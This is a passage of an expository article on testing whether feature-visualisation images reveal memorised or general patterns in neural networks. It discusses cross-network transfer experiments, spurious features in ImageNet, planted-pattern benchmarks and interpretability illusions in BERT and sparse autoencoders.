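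In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) tested synthetic images, which Attri and Guth did not. They trained two VGG11 networks with different starting weights, a deeper VGG13 and a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Gu and Tresp then made images that maximised each class output of one VGG11, using 100 random starts per class, and ran these images through the other three networks. They searched for the images with a generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, because a network can respond unpredictably to inputs unlike any real data.

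They measured dissimilarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the classes:

dissimilarity = p(1) × ln[p(1)/q(1)] + … + p(10) × ln[p(10)/q(10)]

Here p(i) is the probability of class i according to the network used for the search, and q(i) is the probability according to another network. Suppose the first network gives "frog" 99% and splits the rest equally among the other classes. If the second network gives "frog" 90%, the divergence is about 0.07, and if it gives "frog" 1%, the divergence is about 4.5.

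Gu and Tresp found very low dissimilarity between true-label networks, even those with different architectures. Dissimilarity was high between random-label networks, including the two VGG11 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Weight decay and data augmentation did not change this. Dissimilarity rose gradually as the share of random labels increased.

The experiment does not fully support the slogan. The generator produces pictures that look like CIFAR-10 photographs, and any accurate classifier will label a realistic picture of a ship as a ship, so two networks could agree on the label while using different patterns. The random-label networks would also have disagreed about ordinary test photographs, as Attri and Guth found, so their disagreement may have little to do with the search. Running the generator's pictures from before the search through the same networks would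 have provided a baseline. Gu and Tresp also compared only how networks classified the images, not what the images from random-label and true-label networks looked like.

The random-label networks mostly disagreed about the synthetic images, so the search probably did not return many close copies of training photographs. Because these networks had all learned the same labels for those photographs, they would have agreed on a synthetic image that closely reproduced one.

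Normally trained networks also agree on which examples of a category are typical. In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) developed three methods for finding which members of everyday categories, such as birds or fish, a network treats as most and least typical. They applied the methods to 42 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two. According to a summary of the paper, the networks agreed with one another to a significant degree and largely matched human judgements of typicality. A synthetic image that shows a typical member of its class should therefore have a good chance of transferring to other networks. But all 42 networks were trained on ImageNet, so their agreement could also reflect which photographs it contains.

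### Unrecognisable images that fool a second network

Unrecognisable images can transfer between networks. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that look like abstract patterns but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For their transfer experiments, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps those that score higher for some class. The search had the same aim as activation maximisation, but it scored images by class probability and did not use gradients.

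Pairs of networks were trained that differed only in their starting weights, and each network was tested on the images made for the other. Images were also exchanged between two architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The tests used 1,000 images from each ImageNet network and 300 from each MNIST network.

| Networks compared | Same top class | Same top class, both above 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
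| Two ImageNet networks, same architecture | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Two MNIST networks, same architecture | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Images made for GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 20.7% | – |
| Images made for AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 17.3% | – |

Random guessing would produce a match 0.1% of the time on ImageNet and 10% on MNIST, so a substantial share of the images transferred, even between architectures. Many contained a characteristic feature of the class, such as a starfish's orange against blue water or a baseball's red stitching on white. But the networks in each comparison had trained on the same examples, so the experiment cannot distinguish patterns that belong to the data source from patterns memorised from those examples.

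The MNIST figure shows how much more networks can differ on synthetic images than on real ones. The standard version of this network misclassified 0.94% of the test digits. If both networks in the pair were about that accurate, they must have agreed on at least 98% of real digits, but they agreed on fewer than half of the synthetic ones.

When both networks gave an image the same top class, the network used for the search had higher confidence in 96.6% of cases on ImageNet and 92.2% on MNIST. Some decline is expected when a search optimises an image for one network, so lower confidence on a second network is not by itself a sign of memorisation.

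### Networks trained on different photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also varied the training images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained two networks on one half, the first with two hidden layers of 100 units each ("A-small" in the table below) and the second with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units ("A-large"). A third network ("B-small") had the same layer sizes as A-small but was trained on the other half. All three fitted their own half perfectly and misclassified about 2% of the test digits.

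They then computed small adversarial changes to the test digits for each network and tried the changed digits on the other two. In a second round they amplified the changes, raising their standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many digits the second network misclassified.

| Changes computed for | Tested on | Original size | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
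| A-small | A-large | 26.2% | 98% |
| A-large | A-small | 6.25% | 96% |
| A-small | B-small | 5.9% | 43% |
| A-large | B-small | 5.1% | 22% |
| B-small | A-small | 8.2% | 27% |
| B-small | A-large | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The amplified changes transferred almost completely between networks trained on the same digits, and much less between networks trained on different ones. Training data mattered more than architecture, since changes made for A-small fooled A-large, which shares its data, far more often than they fooled B-small, which shares its architecture. Changes transferred across the two halves still caused at least eight times as much error as random noise, so they partly exploited something common to both samples.

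The result is less clear at the original size, where changes made for A-large fooled A-small hardly more often than B-small. There was only one network of each type, so we don't know how much the figures would vary with the starting weights. The networks were simple, with no convolutional layers, and the images were slightly altered digits rather than images synthesised from noise. The experiment's design would still be useful for testing synthetic images.

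### A design with four networks

The smallest version of such a test uses four networks:

1. Group near-duplicates in the training set, then divide the groups at random into halves A and B with equal numbers of images per class.
2. Train two networks on each half (A1 and A2, B1 and B2) with the same architecture and settings but different random seeds. Stop them all at the same training accuracy.
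3. Make synthetic images for one class output of A1, using several random starts and regularisation strengths.
4. Run the images through all four networks and record every logit.
5. Express the target logit as a percentile of the logits that the same network gives to held-out images.
6. Repeat the search on A2, B1 and B2.

Percentiles are necessary because logit scales differ between networks. A "frog" logit of 12 might be higher than any photograph's in one network and ordinary in another. If the held-out set is the CIFAR-10 test set, where a tenth of the images are frogs, a typical frog will fall near the 95th percentile in an accurate network, and a typical image of something else near the 45th. On ImageNet, where each class makes up only 0.1% of the images, a typical photograph of the class would be near the 99.95th percentile, so the researcher should use a comparison set with a larger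 share of the target class.

Percentiles also have a ceiling, and the earlier linear example shows how misleading this can be. In that example, the unit's weights are the average of its n training examples, so they consist of the class signal and stored noise. We run this unit's synthetic input through a second unit whose weights average n different examples of the same kind.

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
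|---|---|---|
| Score on the unit used for the search | 33 | 10.5 |
| Score on a unit with different training examples | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| The latter, in standard deviations above the held-out mean | 6.1 | 82 |
| Share of the score that transfers | 9% | 91% |

In both cases, the synthetic input scores higher on the second unit than almost every held-out example, so its percentile is close to 100. But the last row shows that for n = 10 the input is mostly noise stored from ten examples. In this example, the share of the score that transfers equals the share of the synthetic input that comes from the class signal. The two need not be equal in a real network, but the researcher should still report standard deviations along with the percentiles.

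Four networks are enough to try the method but too few for a firm conclusion. Four networks can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so even if it made no difference which half of the training data a network saw, images would transfer best within the true pairs one time in three. With four networks per half, there are 35 possible divisions, and the probability falls to about 3%.

### How to read the scores

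The percentiles below are made up. They show what a researcher might see for images made on A1, with the CIFAR-10 test set for comparison.

| A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Most likely source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 48 | 41 | The sample in half A |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 | The data source |
| 100 | 46 | 39 | 50 | A1 alone |
| 100 | 98 | 82 | 79 | A mixture |

If the image transfers only to A2, its pattern depends on which photographs were in half A, as we would expect of the advertising board. But the pattern could also be a rare feature that would help on new images, like the upside-down bobsled, if half B contains no example of it. If the whole training set has five such photographs, none of them near-duplicates, the chance that all five end up in the same half is about 1 in 16. Repeating the experiment with a new random division will usually reveal such a chance split, unless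 the feature appears in only one or two photographs. In that case, we can look for nearest neighbours and try removals among the training images in half A.

Transfer to all four networks makes a memorised pattern unlikely, because B1 and B2 never trained on the photographs in half A. It does not show that the pattern would hold outside this dataset, because frogs sit among green leaves in both halves and all four networks can learn to respond to green. The pattern may also be non-robust, since Ilyas and colleagues found that networks can learn non-robust patterns and use them to classify new photographs.

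An off-distribution artefact could also transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier assigns each class a much larger region of image space than the photographs of that class occupy. Separately trained networks might extend these regions in similar directions, so an image far from any photograph could score highly on all of them. Synthetic images can also raise many logits at once because they produce large activations. As a control, the researcher can check the "frog" logit on images made for the other nine classes. If B1 also gives those images high "frog" logits, the transfer is only weak evidence that the original image contains features of frogs.

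If the image activates only A1, there are at least two possible explanations. The pattern could be an off-distribution artefact, or A1 could have stored training photographs in a way that A2 did not. The random-label experiments make the second explanation plausible, since networks that had memorised the same labels still responded differently to other images. The researcher can try to distinguish the two by returning to the comparison of A1's activations on training and held-out images. A clear gap supports memorisation, though the synthetic image may still show something other than what A1 memorised.

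The search method may also cause an image to fail on other networks. In tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised MACO images more often than Fourier images made for the same network. An image should therefore count as failing to transfer only if versions made with other methods fail too.

Mixed results, like those in the last row of the table, are probably common. For example, Szegedy and colleagues' amplified changes caused error rates of 96 to 98% between networks trained on the same half of the data, and 22 to 50% between networks trained on different halves.

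Researchers often want to judge a network already trained on the complete dataset. They can run its synthetic images through the same four networks. If only A1 and A2 respond, the photographs responsible are probably in half A. If none of the four responds, the result is harder to interpret, because networks trained on half as much data may have learned less.

### Hidden units

As with retraining, the test is harder for hidden units, which may have no counterpart in another network. Szegedy and colleagues collected the held-out images that most activated single hidden units and those that most activated random combinations of units in a layer. In both an MNIST network and AlexNet, the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common with each other as those for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye, but the result suggests that a feature one network represents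 in a single unit could be spread over many units in another.

A researcher can look for the most similar unit in the second network by correlating activations over held-out photographs. Searching many candidates raises the highest correlation expected by chance, to about 0.1 for 512 unrelated channels and 1,000 photographs. It is therefore safer to choose the match on one set of photographs and confirm it on another.

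A feature may be spread over several units in the second network, so the researcher can instead fit a linear formula that predicts the original unit's activation from a whole layer of that network. If the formula predicts well on held-out photographs, the researcher can apply it to the synthetic image. A low prediction for that image is ambiguous, because the formula was fitted only to photographs and may fail on very different images. If no such formula predicts the unit's activation even on photographs, the researcher cannot use the transfer test for that unit.

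### When the networks are not independent

Near-duplicates can make a memorised pattern look like a general one. If the researcher assigns images to halves individually, a photograph and its only near-duplicate have a 50% chance of ending up in different halves. With five copies, the chance that both halves get at least one is about 94%. All four networks could then memorise the same advertising board. To prevent this, the design assigns each group of near-duplicates to a single half.

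Pretrained weights cause the same problem, because if all four networks start from a network trained on the complete dataset, they may all inherit what it memorised. An image generator trained on the complete dataset can also add patterns from half B to an image made on A1, so any generator used in the search needs to be trained only on half A.

Networks with the same architecture can agree regardless of their training data. For example, networks that skip positions in the same way may all respond to the same checkerboard. The fall from 64.4% to around 20% between architectures in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, but AlexNet and GoogLeNet also differ in accuracy, with error rates of 42.6% and 31.3%. Adding a network with a different architecture to each half helps separate the effects of architecture and data. If an image made on A1 activates B1 and B2 but neither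 of the new networks, its transfer probably depends on the architecture.

Finally, the search must not use the networks that will test the images. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images for an ensemble of three ImageNet networks with different architectures, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, they found images with an average of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from every network. These images transfer within the ensemble because the search selected them for that average. The median over all classes was 65.2%, which could come from two networks at nearly 98% and a third at zero.

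Searching on an ensemble, such as A1 and B1 together, is still useful because it favours patterns that both halves support. The resulting image can then be tested on A2 and B2. But the search steers away from patterns that only one half supports, so it is a poor way to look for memorised ones.

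## Testing whether the pattern matters on new data

Even if a mostly green synthetic image for "frog" activates all four networks, the green may not help them recognise frogs in photographs from other sources. To find out, a researcher has to derive a prediction from the image and test it on photographs that were not used in making the image.

### From picture to prediction

A prediction is easier to test if it specifies the photographs, the output and the size of the effect. For example, it might state that the network will label frogs on roads as "frog" at least 10 percentage points less often than frogs among leaves, whereas "the network relies on green" is too vague to be proved wrong. Before running the network on any of the photographs, the researcher writes down the prediction, how many photographs to collect and the reasons for excluding any. Synthetic images usually show several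 things at once, so a researcher who saw the results first could easily find something in the image that fits them.

There are three ways to test such a prediction:

- **Comparing:** collect new photographs with and without the pattern. All the images are real, but the two sets may also differ in other respects.
- **Masking:** cover the pattern in photographs that contain it, and see whether the class score falls.
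- **Inserting:** paste the pattern into photographs that lack it, and see whether the score rises.

Masking or inserting a pattern takes fewer photographs than comparing two separate sets, because each photograph serves as its own control. Suppose inserting a pattern changes the network's answer to "frog" in 8 of 50 photographs and never changes it away from "frog". If changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. With two separate sets of 50 photographs, a difference this large (50% against 66%) would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

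But the edit itself can affect the network. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) point out that covering only an object leaves its outline visible, while covering a whole rectangle can hide much of the scene. Accurate outlines also take a lot of work to draw. A useful control is to cover an equal area elsewhere in the photograph or, when the edit inserts a pattern, to paste in an unrelated one.

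Insertion can also succeed with a memorised pattern, because pasting the advertising board into any photograph would strongly activate the memorising unit M. So the researcher should also check whether the pattern is more common in new photographs of the class than in other photographs.

### Academic gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow made two predictions from their ResNet-18 prototypes, which had scored well on path similarity. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much fainter face, so they predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also showed a face.

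For the first prediction, they collected 50 photographs per group from the internet and tried to match the groups in image quality, setting and size. For the second, they made sure that the photographs of mortarboards with faces did not show gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns, lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | – |
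| Gowns, darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | – |
| Mortarboards without faces | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with faces | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the first could easily be due to chance. For two groups of n photographs with accuracies p and q, the standard error of the difference is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With 50 photographs per group, the standard error is about 9.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 12.5 points runs from about −6 to 31. The group sizes also don't fit the results, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. With 40 per group, the figures would be exactly 29 and 24 correct answers, and the standard error would be 10.5 points. Detecting a true difference of 12.5 points 80% of the time would take about 220 photographs per group.

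The mortarboard result is stronger. Tagade and Rumbelow do not give the group sizes, but if each group had 50 photographs, the difference of 21.8 points would be almost three standard errors. The probability of "academic gown" also rose fivefold, as expected if the network had learned to associate faces with gowns. However, a cap on someone's head may take up less of the photograph than a cap on its own. Pasting faces into the photographs that lack them would help separate the two explanations.

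Neither test shows how much the prototypes contributed to the predictions. Someone who knew that ImageNet contains more lighter-skinned people might have made the first prediction without seeing a prototype. Asking a second group to predict from the class names alone would provide a baseline.

If the differences are real, they suggest a bias in the dataset. Tagade and Rumbelow report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in ImageNet's training photographs. Memorisation of individual examples is a poor explanation, because it would not improve accuracy on one group of new photographs unless some of them duplicated training photographs. Duplicates are possible, since both sets of photographs came from the internet.

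### Patterns that pass an ordinary test split

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for dataset-specific patterns in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to get recognisable synthetic images. In this network, the logit for each class is a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations in the second-to-last layer, plus a constant, with different weights for each class.

They calculated these products for all the training photographs of a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of products that vary together. The logit can then be written as

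logit = α(1) + … + α(2048) + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component. For "hummingbird", the second component responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training photographs of that class.

The search for spurious patterns had four steps:

1. For each of the 128 components that varied most, start from a plain grey image and maximise α instead of the logit. The search ran for 200 steps, with a limit on the total change to the image to prevent unnaturally strong activations.
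2. Keep the ten components whose synthetic images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.
3. Show a person each synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and heatmaps of the areas responsible.
4. Mark the component as spurious if the synthetic image and the photographs mainly show something other than the class object, and the heatmaps highlight it.

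Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours altogether. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues then tested whether such a feature was enough to produce the class label in real photographs. They sorted the nine million photographs of the OpenImages collection by α and looked for ones showing the feature without the class object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Two of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

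An ordinary test split is unlikely to reveal this problem. If 15% of hummingbird photographs show a feeder, about 7 or 8 of the 50 validation photographs will too, but they also show a hummingbird, so relying on the feeder doesn't lower the network's accuracy on them and may even raise it. The error would show up on photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, which the test set may not contain. An ordinary test split can reveal the problem when two classes share a pattern. For example, water jets appear more often in photographs of fireboats than of fountains, and the network mislabelled many ImageNet fountains as fireboats.

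Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features to compare classifiers. The score is how often a network gives a real test photograph of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives a photograph showing only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is ideal. They also tested a correction that removes the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit.

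| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, trained only on ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

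ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset in which some of the spurious features, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, have their own classes. Pretraining on it improved the score for both architectures, which supports the view that the problem comes mainly from the data. The correction reduced the ResNet-50's test accuracy by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues trace several of the new errors to test photographs in which the class object is not visible, such as some for "balance beam" and "puck". Before the correction, the network had classified these photographs correctly by relying on spurious features.

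The dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already mislabelled, so the scores do not measure how often networks make such mistakes on ordinary photographs. This selection lowers the scores of those four classifiers and probably of similar networks. To measure the actual error rate, researchers would need to collect photographs of feeders without first checking how any network labels them.

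Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied patterns that are harder to describe in words. On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's answer until only 5% of each image remained, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. Four people classified 100 of these images with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

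| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.17% | 75.08% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.76% | 75.15% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.08% | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.96% | 75.25% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.27% | 45.24% |

The second row is unsurprising, because the program chose the pixels to preserve the network's answer. Carter and colleagues base their main conclusion on the fourth row. New networks trained only on the selected pixels classified test images almost as well as networks given full images, so the pixels seem to contain patterns that hold throughout the benchmark. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy. The pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often near the image borders. In a photograph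 of a pizza, they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table.

But the choice of pixels may reveal the class. The network that chose the pixels in each test image had access to the whole image. If it tended to keep pixels on the left for frogs and on the right for trucks, a new network could learn the classes from the positions alone. The last row avoids this problem, and its accuracy of 51.27% is still about five times chance. Scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class, though much less than the fourth row suggests.

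On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on full images and on selected pixels fell by the same amount, so this test does not show that these patterns fail elsewhere either. CIFAR-10-C changes image quality but keeps the same objects in front of the same backgrounds. New data can expose a dataset-specific pattern only if they break the link between the pattern and the class, as photographs of empty bird feeders do.

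Carter and colleagues also tested the selected pixels on other networks. One ResNet-18 was 94.8% accurate on the pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet-18 was only 25.8% accurate on the same pixels. Networks trained on the same photographs can evidently rely on different parts of an image, so a pattern that fails to transfer to another network is not necessarily memorised.

### Planted patterns with a known answer

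Nobody knows every pattern that good synthetic images should reveal in an ordinary network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting 12 patterns in an already trained ResNet-50. They trained it for two more passes through ImageNet, after altering or relabelling a small share of the photographs so that each pattern appeared with a wrong label. For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points. They then measured how often each pattern produced the planted label in validation photographs.

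| Type of pattern | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin | 82.0–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | Fork | 30.8–42.8% |

A modest success rate in an insertion test doesn't mean that the pattern is unimportant. The network was deliberately trained to link forks with cicadas, yet inserting a fork changed its answer to "cicada" only 30.8% of the time.

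For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at ten synthetic images per pattern and tried to pick the planted pattern from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best method, people chose correctly only 49% of the time. Images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing sign of success, whether they targeted the class output or hidden units associated with it. Images for the same class outputs were much more helpful when a small auxiliary network generated them. None of the methods revealed the style patterns.

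A synthetic image can thus omit a pattern that the network certainly uses, so a pattern's absence from the image is weak evidence that the network does not use it. The other methods that did well searched for patches that changed the network's prediction when pasted into photographs, so they already included an insertion test. One of them used pieces of real photographs as the patches.

The benchmark has only 12 patterns, and choosing from eight options is easier than describing an unknown pattern. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted patterns especially strongly, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to find.

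*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which one team beat the 49% record. The teams also tried to identify four more planted objects that the organisers had kept secret. Tagade and Rumbelow used a modified version of their prototypes to identify the spoon, carrot and chair, but guessed "Christmas tree" instead of "potted plant". They had found that when they maximised the logit, the stronger natural features of the class tended to hide planted patterns, so they changed the objective and added a term that made the images differ from one another.

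Two teams identified all four objects, and both had compared the altered network with an unaltered one. One of them ranked words by how much more strongly the altered network responded to the corresponding concepts, without synthesising images. Style patterns remained difficult for all the methods. An unaltered version is rarely available for an ordinary network, but when a researcher suspects particular training photographs, a network retrained without them could be used for the comparison instead.

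### Natural images need the same test

A description of a unit based on the photographs that activate it most is a prediction about what else will activate it. That prediction may hold only for the collection the photographs came from, even though real photographs may seem safer to interpret than synthetic images. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 activations in its final layer.

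In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear but misleading description of the neuron.

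Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were strongly activating or random. Some sets came from single neurons and others from random directions, which are random weighted sums of all 768 activations.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
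| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for images. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

This is partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but their topic differs from one collection to another. Some annotators were also much quicker to see patterns than others.

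Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across all four text collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested many neuron-word pairs to see whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. The rates expected by chance were 1.7% in one collection and almost zero in all four.

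The same could happen with images. A channel's strongest ImageNet photographs might all show bobsleds, while its strongest photographs in a collection of street scenes show motorcycles. Testing a "bobsled" description on held-out ImageNet photographs would appear to confirm it. A better test is to write the description from one collection and use it to predict activations in another, with random directions as a control.

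*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that drawing examples from a mix of text sources reduces the problem, but concedes that a neuron could still activate most strongly on text from only one of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) connects the BERT result with later work on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a layer's activations into separate features. It cites evidence that these features can look interpretable even when the model being studied is random.

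Recent studies have tested descriptions of these features in several ways:

- *New images.* *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used descriptions to predict activations on ten held-out images per feature. For the type of autoencoder that did worst, tested on photographs of birds, predictions correlated significantly with the real activations for 52.5% of features. With so few images, the test can easily miss a weak relationship.
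- *Weaker activations.* In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to spot an example that did not activate a feature among others that did. They were up to 20% more accurate when the other examples came from the feature's strongest activations instead of its weakest. A test that uses only the strongest examples can therefore make a feature seem easier to understand than it is.
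- *New text.* *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which text written to match a description failed to activate the feature. One description was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that testing a feature's description on other datasets can show that the description is wrong, but whether the model uses the feature is a separate causal question. For an image classifier, masking or inserting the pattern tests this directly.
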